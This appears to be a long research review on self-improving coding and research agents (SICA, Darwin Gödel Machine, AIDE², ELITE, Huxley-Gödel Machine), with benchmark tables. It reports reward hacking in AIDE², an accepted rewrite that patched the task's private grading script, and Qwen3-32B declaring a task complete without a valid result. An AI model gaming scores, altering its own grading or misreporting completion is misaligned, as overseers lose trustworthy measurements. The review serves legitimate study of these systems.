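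| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | not tested | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst meta-agents differ by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and a different model leads on each. Qwen3-32B fixes only 3.6% of the software issues itself, but its edits raised other agents' scores by 7.8 points, compared with 7.4 points for Opus 4.6, which fixes 74.2%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the best meta-agent on SkillsBench.

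One SkillsBench task suggests how a small model can match a larger one at writing skills. The task agent had to write a query that counts events in a log of computing jobs. Running on Opus 4.6 without a skill, it omitted the filter for events that mark the end of a job and scored 0.67. Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B each wrote a skill from earlier runs. Both skills listed the same five steps, including the missing filter, and the task agent scored 1.0 with either one. The skills differed in wording and in how they implemented a ten-minute time window. Writing down a procedure like this takes much less ability than completing a long task without mistakes.

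Lin and colleagues advise builders to spend their money on a stronger task agent rather than a stronger meta-agent. To test this, they paired the weakest of their three fixed task agents with its best meta-agent, and the strongest with its worst. The strongest task agent still scored 18.6 to 35.2 points higher, depending on the benchmark. The advice is good for anyone who can afford a stronger task agent, but the meta-agent runs only while someone is improving the system, whereas the task agent runs on every job afterwards. A company that needs a cheap task agent to process a million invoices may therefore find an expensive meta-agent worth the money, even for a gain of two points.

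### What a flat result can mean

In this experiment, task skill does not predict improvement skill. The models may be about equally good at improving agents, or the experiment may have been too easy to show which ones are better.

The permitted edits were narrow. On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, the meta-agent could change only skills. On MCP-Atlas, it could also rewrite the system prompt and append to memory. It could not change tools or control code on any benchmark. By contrast, access to the whole harness roughly doubled the gains in *EMHO*, and the winning edit in Meta-Harness on TerminalBench-2 was a piece of code. A meta-agent that programs well has little chance to use that ability when writing instructions.

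The procedure was fixed too. Every meta-agent received the same prompt, which told it to prefer small, targeted updates to broad rewrites, and ready-made feedback that included the grader's comments. The meta-agent did not decide which tasks to run next, and the loop applied its edits without first checking that they raised the score. Fixing the procedure was necessary to compare the models fairly, but it left almost no room for an experimenter's judgment, which is part of the skill the comparison was supposed to measure.

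The results on MCP-Atlas, where the meta-agent had the widest permissions, partly fit this explanation. Five of the six models with a task score rank in the same order in both roles: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, breaks the pattern badly, because it passes only 3.6% of the tasks but ties with Haiku 4.5 as an editor. With so few models and an exception removed after the fact, the matching order is a hint at most. The experiment is worth repeating with access to the full harness.

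The experiment's scoring may also have hidden differences between meta-agents. The formula for Δ refers to the final harness, but Lin and colleagues scored each task during the evolution, using the harness as it stood when the task agent reached that task. This way, no task can influence an edit before its own score is final, so a meta-agent can't gain by writing a task's answer into the harness. But the average mixes scores from early and late versions of the harness. Suppose a benchmark has ten batches. One meta-agent makes a single edit after the first batch that raises scores on all later batches by ten points. Another adds two points after every batch, so its harness raises scores by 18 points on the last one. Averaged over the ten batches, both gain nine points, although the second meta-agent's harness ends up far better.

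The differences are also small compared with the noise. On SkillsBench, one task is worth 1.2 points. Across the three task agents, Qwen3.5-9B's edits added ten passes and Opus 4.6's added six, so Qwen's lead is four passes out of 258. The paper describes SkillsBench scores as averages over five trials, but every score in its tables corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 86, which would be rare for five-trial averages. If each score comes from one trial, the lead is even less reliable.

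On SWE-bench Verified, a pass rate over 500 tasks has a sampling error of about two points. If seven equally good meta-agents had independent errors of that size, their best and worst averages over three task agents would typically be about three points apart. The observed gap was 2.3 points. Using the same tasks for every meta-agent should reduce the error, while randomness in the editing process increases it. Repeated runs would show which effect is larger, but the tables contain only one score for each pairing.

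The data therefore can't establish that Qwen3.5-9B is a better editor than Opus 4.6, or that the two are equal. They do rule out a large advantage for strong models in this kind of editing, since a 70-point difference in task skill produced no visible difference in the value of the edits. That supports only part of Gu's claim. Task skill did not predict skill at improving an agent here, but a builder would need a specialist improver only if some models were much better at improving agents than others, and in this case nearly any model would do.

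### Task agents that can't use good edits

The other half of the experiment varies the task agent and keeps the three meta-agents fixed. Here the models differ a great deal. For each benchmark, the table lists the starting score and the best score with edits from any of the three meta-agents, both in percent, and the benefit in points.

| Task agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
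|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 (+2.6) | 61.0 → 64.6 (+3.6) | 25.6 → 31.4 (+5.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 (+2.8) | 54.0 → 57.2 (+3.2) | 24.4 → 27.9 (+3.5) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 (+2.4) | 42.4 → 46.0 (+3.6) | 5.8 → 20.9 (+15.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 (+15.8) | 28.0 → 35.0 (+7.0) | 0.0 → 7.0 (+7.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 (+19.3) | 25.0 → 29.3 (+4.3) | 4.7 → 5.8 (+1.1) |
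| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 (+4.4) | 3.6 → 4.6 (+1.0) | 0.0 → 5.8 (+5.8) |

On SWE-bench Verified, mid-strength models gained the most. Opus 4.6 gained little, partly because it already passed most of the tasks. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but gained only 4.4 points. The pattern also holds for gains as a share of the possible improvement, which were 24% for Qwen3-235B, about 10% for Opus 4.6 and less than 5% for Qwen3-32B.

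The pattern is weaker on MCP-Atlas and does not hold on SkillsBench, where Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B start from almost the same low score, but Haiku 4.5 gains 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B gains 1.1. Benefit also tends to overstate improvement because it takes the best of three results. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the three meta-agents made Haiku 4.5 slightly worse, and its listed benefit of 2.4 points comes entirely from the third.

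To find out why weak models gain so little, Lin and colleagues examined their SkillsBench traces. A skill helps only if the task agent loads its text into context. Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in 96% of its runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 45% and Qwen3-32B in 25%. In one run, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the loading request in the same message as its analysis and plan. The environment accepts one action at a time, so it rejected the message, and the agent continued without the skill's instructions.

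After loading a skill, an agent still has to follow it. A judge model, Sonnet 4.6, turned each loaded skill into a list of instructions and checked the trace, with model names removed, to see whether the agent had followed them. Opus 4.6 followed its skills in 76% of the runs in which it loaded one, and Qwen3-32B in 14%. In a task to turn an essay into an audiobook, the skill listed one text-to-speech method to try first and others to use if it failed. Qwen3-32B tried the first, got a missing-file error, never tried the alternatives, and eventually declared the task complete without a valid recording.

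Weak models also follow the instructions less closely as a task goes on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge rated Qwen3-32B's adherence at 0.52 just after it loaded a skill and 0.13 on the final turn. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus 4.6's only from 0.89 to 0.80. A skill whose most important step comes at the end, such as checking a total before submitting it, would therefore do little for the weakest model.

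Qwen3-235B is the clearest example of the difference between the two failures. It loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them only 35% of the time, which fits its tiny gain on SkillsBench. But it gained more than any other model on SWE-bench Verified, so the ability to use edits must depend on the kind of task as well as the model.

This matters for an agent that edits itself, because it has to both write a useful edit and follow it. Qwen3-32B's edits helped other agents on SWE-bench Verified almost as much as any model's did, but it gained little from edits by stronger models. If a builder used it in both roles and the score barely moved, the builder might conclude that one agent can't improve itself, even though the weakness would be in following edits rather than writing them. Gu's failed single-agent attempt may have had the same problem.

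### Training a small model to improve larger ones

Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, trained a meta-agent instead of comparing existing models. The meta-agent, a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters, writes workflows for stronger models such as GPT-4o-mini. A workflow is a Python function, like the agents that Meta Agent Search produces, and it can call the stronger model any number of times. After each attempt, the meta-agent receives the accuracy and some of the questions the workflow got wrong, then writes a new version.

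Training directly rewards improvement. A workflow gets a reward of 1 if it beats all the earlier ones, 0.5 if it beats only the previous one, and 0 otherwise. If accuracy starts at 50% and the next three workflows reach 58%, 54% and 56%, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. Each example is weighted exponentially by its reward, so a workflow with a reward of 1 counts about 12 times as much as one with a reward of 0. Training on 212 recorded sequences of one or two attempts took about one hour of GPU time.

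Across seven question sets, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions each time, the trained meta-agent beat its untrained version by 0.8 to 16 points. The largest gain came on GSM Hard, a set of math word problems with large numbers, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 76.6%. The workflow the trained meta-agent designed for this set has GPT-4o-mini write five programs for each problem, runs them, and returns the most common result. A hand-designed workflow that took a vote over five written answers scored only 45.0%, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain. Training also raised scores on two sets the meta-agent had not trained on, by 6.1 points in graduate-level science and 2.7 in programming.

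Copying the recorded workflows without weighting them by reward was much less reliable. It improved some results but lowered accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 86.0% to 72.4%. The meta-agent seems to have needed information about which designs had worked, not just practice writing designs.

Nie and colleagues also report that their small model beat GPT-4o as a meta-agent. Some of that advantage comes from the procedure, because even before training, the 7B model in their loop did better on all seven sets than GPT-4o did in Meta Agent Search. But the trained model also beat GPT-4o on two sets of math problems when both used their loop, so a much smaller model can be the better meta-agent.

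This result is stronger evidence of a distinct improvement skill than a flat curve is, because brief training in one role raised performance in that role while the model answering the questions stayed the same. It also suggests that the similar scores of the seven untrained meta-agents are not a natural limit, at least where a meta-agent is allowed to write code. However, the main comparisons don't include the 7B model's own accuracy on the questions before and after training, and learning to design better math workflows might also have made it better at math. The questions were also short and had known answers, and the models answering them are now old, so the result may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

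### Choosing experiments when another agent writes the code

A meta-agent in an open-ended search also has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates that decision in AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment but cannot write or run code. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment, runs it on one GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in coding ability should have little effect on the outcome.

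The aim is a better dataset or trained model rather than a better task agent, so this is closely related to improvement skill as defined here but not identical to it. In both cases, a model reads the results of earlier attempts, guesses at a cause and chooses a change to test.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure the Researcher's efficiency with a *compute multiplier*. If a human expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and the model reaches it in 20, its multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead, so a model that spends 40 hours on a result the expert reached in 10 gets a multiplier of 0.25. For the human baseline, they recruited 24 researchers, paid them to study the relevant literature first, gave them the same Coder and budget, and kept the best attempt on each of the eight tasks.

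Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was more efficient than the best expert attempts, but by an uncertain margin. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress slows late in a run, when even a small lead in score can be worth many hours of computing.

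These large differences between models contrast with the flat curve for harness edits. A Researcher has up to 40 GPU hours, chooses every experiment itself and works on tasks where the best possible score is far better than what the experts achieved. A stronger model therefore has many more chances to make better decisions as a Researcher than as a meta-agent that writes skill files from ready-made feedback. This makes it more likely that the flat curve reflects the narrow form of editing in that experiment, and that stronger models have an advantage in more open-ended improvement work.

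The rise in multipliers doesn't show whether improvement skill and task skill are one ability or two. Newer models are also better at coding and most other tasks, so multipliers would rise in much the same way if a single general ability drove everything. Telling the two apart would require models with similar coding skill that differ clearly as Researchers, or models that are similar as Researchers but differ clearly in coding skill.

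Jaffe and Sherburn also compared dividing the work with a typical setup in which a single agent does everything. They found no evidence that dividing it brought out less of the models' ability to choose experiments. Splitting the roles seems to do no harm on these tasks, but the comparison also gives no evidence that a single agent is worse at deciding how to improve its own work.

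## One coding agent that edits itself

The case for using one agent as both meta-agent and task agent is strongest in coding, where a builder can point the agent at its own source folder instead of a customer's project. Ren and colleagues note that software tests also provide plenty of automatic feedback.

### The overlap assumption

A loop with one agent in both roles rests on the assumption that the skills that earn a high score on a coding benchmark are the same skills needed to diagnose and rewrite the agent. If so, every gain in task skill also makes the agent better at editing itself in the next round, and the gains can compound.

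To put it exactly, let S(a) be agent a's average benchmark score, and let G(a, b) be the average rise in S when agent a edits agent b. The assumption is that

S(a′) > S(a)  implies  G(a′, b) > G(a, b)

for the same agent b.

An agent that garbles files while fixing a customer's bug will garble its own files too, and a better editing tool helps with both. It is less certain that skill at fixing bugs helps an agent diagnose its own failures. A benchmark task usually starts with a description of the bug, whereas an agent's own trace may show only that it opened the same file nine times and ran out of time. Working out from that trace what to change has to come before writing any code, and bug-fixing benchmarks only partly test this skill.

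### SICA

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, removed the distinction between task agent and meta-agent. Their system, SICA, starts as a coding agent that can open files, overwrite them, run shell commands and hand parts of a job to sub-agents. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the current version on the benchmarks and store its code and results in an archive.
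2. Promote the best version so far to meta-agent.
3. Have it look through the archive, pick one improvement and write it into its own codebase.
4. Make the result the current version and return to step 1.

"Best" does not simply mean most accurate. For each problem, the utility is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

with cost capped at $10 and time at 300 seconds. If the agent hits the five-minute limit, U is halved. An agent that solves a problem in two minutes for $2 gets 0.85. One that fails in one minute for $1 still gets 0.425, which is more than the 0.35 for an agent that has a correct $2 solution in place when the time runs out. The rule can therefore promote a fast agent over a more accurate one.

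The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 51%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13, and a peak of 53% in round 14. On 50 competitive programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%. The agent soon gave itself tools that change part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and in round 9 it added one that parses the code to find where a name is defined.

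Part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from working faster under a time limit. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably kept the starting score below what the model could do, and that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing. They also did not run a comparison in which the starting version made all the edits. SICA is good evidence that an agent can raise its own score by editing itself, but it does not show whether the promoted versions were better editors than the original.

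A separate run on reasoning problems went much less well. It used AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent's main model could pass problems to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. The whole agent averaged 76%, and its edits brought little improvement. In many traces, the main model had just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components, which were meant to induce careful reasoning, interrupted a model already trained to reason.

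This limits what harness edits can do, and the same limit would apply to a separate meta-agent. A coding agent without a good editing tool can build one, but an agent whose model already answers most questions correctly has no comparable missing part to add.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Always editing the best version can keep a search stuck on its early ideas. Robeyns and colleagues found that SICA's early ideas shaped its later ones, so a poor start, such as a focus on caching open files, led to more variations on the same idea. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the search branch from any earlier version that still works. The system tests each change, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical program, changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

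The first agent in the archive has just two tools, a command line and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round starts by choosing a parent. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of all the weights. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children. Its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to branch from the weaker one. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless its score is perfect.

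The parent then receives a description of one change and implements it in a copy of its own code. The resulting child attempts ten benchmark tasks, which test whether it can still edit a codebase. Children that can't are discarded. The rest go on to more tasks and enter the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a SWE-bench Verified subset, up from 20.0%. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 programming exercises in languages including Python, C++ and Rust. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. These results imply that the score on the other 175 exercises, which did not guide the search, rose from roughly 14% to 29%.

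Many of the edits are what a programmer might have suggested. The agent learned to view a range of lines, to replace a single string, and to take its earlier attempts into account. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose among them. This last change persists, so it counts as self-improvement, but it works by using more computation per task, and the better agents cost more to run than the original.

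Some of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original scored 19.0%. On Polyglot, almost none of the improvement remained when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced o3-mini. The evolved agent scored 36.8% and the original scored 35.6%.

### Freezing the editor and removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed. In one, the starting agent wrote every edit, so the archive grew but the editor never improved. In another, the system had no archive, and the agent always edited its latest working version. A third always branched from the highest-scoring agent, as SICA does.

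| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Editor frozen | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The frozen editor produced around 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks. Letting the editor improve added another 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. This is the best evidence in the paper for the overlap assumption, and it contradicts Gu's remark that one agent improving itself "didn't work" if that remark is read as a general claim. Improved coding agents also seem to have broken the new agents they created less often. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the editor was frozen.

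The comparison has limits, though. The frozen editor was the crude starting agent, which had to overwrite a whole file to change one line. Beating it shows that a better coding agent makes a better editor than a poor one. AutoAgent's meta-agent is a finished coding agent from the start, and Zhang and colleagues did not test their system against an editor of that kind. Spending also differed, even though the runs had the same number of rounds. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the frozen-editor and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes a ten-point gap hard to dismiss as luck, but the paper gives only one result for each of the reduced versions.

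Removing the archive hurt performance far more than freezing the editor did. Without the archive, the agent gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, though it was still editing itself. One bad edit became the starting point for every later version. Self-editing was worthwhile only when the system could return to an earlier version.

### Who decides what to change

According to the appendix of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, a separate model analyzes each parent's logs, although the main text describes the parent analyzing its own. The model is o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues chose because it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. A hand-written prompt contains the parent's code, the trace of a failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It also includes advice, such as avoiding endless loops.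 From this, o1 has to propose one improvement that would help on any project and describe it as a GitHub issue for a software engineer to implement.

SWE-bench tasks are also GitHub issues, so each self-edit is the kind of problem the agent was already being scored on. Another model does the diagnosis, and the agent can't edit the diagnostic prompt, the rule for choosing parents or the archive. The frozen-editor result therefore supports the half of the overlap assumption about rewriting code, but it doesn't test whether better coding agents are better at diagnosing themselves. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do its own diagnosis, and they return to this fixed step as a limitation in *Hyperagents*.

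Better evidence can improve a diagnosis even if the editor's coding ability stays the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that earlier self-editing agents worked from one failed trace at a time. Their agent can also compare its traces from two tasks, or compare its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose one failure could come from the search tool, the editing tool or the time limit, and another from the editing tool or the prompt. If a single defect caused both, it must be in the editing tool. With this method, an agent running on the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot through harness edits alone. Liu and colleagues also report that the method gave better results than using single traces.

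A self-editing agent can also use different models for different roles. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and used o3-mini for the benchmark tasks, GPT-5-mini to write the edits and GPT-5.4 to compare the edited agents before testing them. Within 30 steps the agent reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot set, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after 80 steps, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The "one agent" in such a system is one harness run with several models, so a gain may come as much from the model that writes the edits as from the harness becoming more capable.

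### Building tools in the middle of a task

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. They added instructions for writing new tools as scripts, and after every step they ask the agent in a short message whether a new tool would help. There is no separate diagnostic model, so the agent must notice for itself what is slowing it down.

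One of the agent's tools replaces text in a file and prints a warning if the text isn't there. The standard shell command for this, sed, reports success even when the text is missing, so an agent can continue as if it had changed the file. For a library catalog project, the agent wrote a script that turns the catalog's binary records into readable text. The need for this script would have been hard to predict before the agent started on the issue.

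On the full SWE-bench Verified set, tool-building raised the score from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 74.2% to 77.4% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The average cost with Claude rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per task. In a smaller test on 50 tasks with Claude, the plain agent solved 62%. Allowing it to build tools raised this only to 64%, and adding a human-written reminder after each step raised it to 76%. The model could evidently improve its own tools but rarely did so usefully without the reminder.

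Self-editing seems to help only when the underlying model is capable enough. With GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, the score on the same 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14%. The model misunderstood the purpose of custom tools and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a self-improvement last. It still weakens the argument that an agent in the middle of a task will carry its mistakes into redesigning itself. The agent diagnosed its tools in the same session, with the whole unfinished task still in context, and the edits helped. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later tasks, which would make the improvements last.

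### AIDE², where the task is itself improvement

Machine-learning research, which TasteVal also used, resembles nearly all of a meta-agent's work, whereas fixing a bug resembles only part of it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to an agent that does this kind of research. In its system, AIDE², a lower-level research agent tries to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed dollar budget. An upper-level research agent of the same general design rewrites the lower-level agent's code.

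The lower agent sees a public score as it works and finally submits one solution for each task. A private test on data it has never seen then grades that solution. If x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and rₜ is the private score, the agent's grade over T tasks is

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(x̂ₜ)

A rewrite is kept only if it raises this grade. Getting better at exploiting the public score doesn't help an agent unless its solutions also do well on the private data. The budget is fixed, so an agent can't improve by using a larger one, which makes this a stricter test than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

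In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the search tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

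The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies and reads a short summary instead, which cut the typical prompt to between a seventh and a fiftieth of its former length. It also kept a rule meant to avoid picking solutions that had scored well by luck, but the rule never changed a choice in the held-out runs.

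Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which a solution raises the measured score without achieving the real aim. They asked the agents to speed up small GPU programs, then checked how much of the speedup remained when a real model's training used them. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, a difference of about nine of the 38 test cases, although nobody had selected for this.

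However, the agent had some influence over the hidden grade. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was sensible, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But an accepted rewrite had changed the grading, which may explain some of the rise in grade.

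For most of this work, AIDE² had one agent edit another rather than itself. The human-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals in the main run, and the agent it was rewriting ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model. The rewrites show that a research agent can improve a similar agent. To test whether the improved agent was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test*. They took the best version from the first 50 steps and had it edit a copy of itself for 50 more, in three separate runs. In three other runs, the human-built agent edited the same copy. The average final grade was 0.780 when the improved agent did the editing and 0.782 when the human-built agent did.

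Srikanth and colleagues call this inconclusive. The improved agent neared its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40, but three runs each are too few to establish a difference in speed. Still, this test included a strong human-built editor, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison lacked. There, the self-improving editor beat a crude frozen editor by ten points or more. Here, it roughly tied with an editor that engineers had spent two years on. Self-editing was therefore workable in both cases, but only the Darwin Gödel Machine's result is evidence that it produces a better improver.

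### What the outside tests contribute

SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all use task scores to decide which versions to build on. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that works without those scores. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes seven changes to the current agent and implements each one separately. It then compares the resulting programs and combines the parts that work together into one new version. Fixed scripts check that the programs run and keep their required interfaces, and that the merged version can make tool calls. No version attempts a benchmark task until the search is over.

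The table gives average scores from three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, to guide its search. Neither system used the other two benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
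| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE without the checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

On the tasks that guided its search, the Darwin Gödel Machine did slightly better than ELITE. It made no progress on the others, although ELITE's results show that progress was possible. Choosing which versions to keep by their scores can evidently favor edits that help on the search tasks and little else. Scores may also matter less with stronger models than they did with the models of 2024. With Claude Opus 5.5, ELITE improved an established coding agent from 71.7% to 83.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks and by six to eight points on the other two benchmarks.

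Selecting agents by score can sometimes improve results on new tasks. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) split Polyglot into tasks that guided the search and 145 held-out tasks. Their best method raised the average held-out score over 12 runs from 57.4% to 65.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 22.0% to 28.4% with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. These gains are much smaller than those reported for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine on their search tasks.

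ELITE worked without scores, but it needed the checks. When the system accepted every version, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. Of the seven programs from one early round, six later scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the seventh scored 3.3%. A coding agent can improve itself in its own domain, but in these experiments it needed checks outside its control to reject the versions it had broken.

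## Why the highest-scoring agent may not produce the best successors

A self-improvement loop has to choose which version to edit next. SICA always picks the top scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks at random, but favors high scorers and versions with few children. Both rules rely on the overlap assumption, that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score only weakly predicts the quality of its later descendants. They call an agent's ability to produce better agents its metaproductivity. Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), selects agents by an estimate of this ability instead of by score.

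### Scoring a version by its descendants

A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. *Clade metaproductivity* (CMP) is the expected quality of the best agent in a version's clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over the final clade of a

U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. E is the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go if a is edited next.

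Most of those descendants don't exist yet, so HGM estimates CMP from the ones that do. It pools their test results with the version's own:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in a's clade / (passes + failures in a's clade)

The definition uses the best member of the clade, while the estimate uses an average, so one excellent agent among several broken ones could go unnoticed. HGM partly corrects for this by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, which increases their weight in the average.

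The search repeats three steps:

1. Decide whether to edit or test. With N test results so far, HGM creates a new version if the tree has no more than N^0.6 members. Otherwise, it runs another test. After 800 results, this allows about 55 versions.
2. To choose a version to edit, draw a random number for each one from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)), where s and f are the passes and failures in its clade. The version with the highest number edits itself.
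3. To choose a version to test, make the same kind of draw from each version's own passes and failures. The winner attempts one more task.

The Beta distribution is centered close to the pass rate and narrows as results accumulate. Draws for a version with few results therefore vary widely, and sometimes one is the highest, which lets HGM gather more results on that version. This method is called Thompson sampling. The factor τ, the total budget divided by the remaining budget, starts at 1 and rises, so later draws increasingly favor the versions with the best estimates.

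### A worked example

In this invented family tree, each version has attempted 50 tasks. The last column applies the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula.

| Version | Edited from | Own score | Score pooled with descendants | Chance in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | – | 15/50 (30%) | 165/350 (47.1%) | 2% |
| A | Root | 30/50 (60%) | 68/150 (45.3%) | 11% |
| B | Root | 29/50 (58%) | 82/150 (54.7%) | 11% |
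| A1 | A | 20/50 (40%) | 20/50 (40%) | 13% |
| A2 | A | 18/50 (36%) | 18/50 (36%) | 9% |
| B1 | B | 27/50 (54%) | 27/50 (54%) | 28% |
| B2 | B | 26/50 (52%) | 26/50 (52%) | 26% |

SICA's rule selects A, even though both of A's children did much worse than A. B scored slightly lower than A, but its children kept most of its performance. Pooling the results ranks B first and A fifth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives A and B almost the same chance of being chosen, because it uses only a version's own score and number of children. It would most often choose B1, which has a decent score and no children yet. About 65% of its edits would go to B or B's children.

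In HGM, with τ = 1, B's draw is higher than A's about 95% of the time. B1 and B2 have fewer results, so their draws vary more, and one of them will often be higher than B's. HGM still applies the next edit to B or one of its children more than nine times in ten.

### Correlations, scores and computing time

To measure the mismatch, Wang, Piękos and colleagues recorded the best score among each version's descendants after each search had ended. They then calculated how well each system's selection measure predicted that score. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the measure is the version's own score. For HGM, it is the pooled score, but they excluded the version's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant so that the measure would not include part of the outcome it was predicting.

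The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no predictive power. The weighted correlations count predictions more heavily when they are based on more test results.

| System | SWE-bench Verified subset, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
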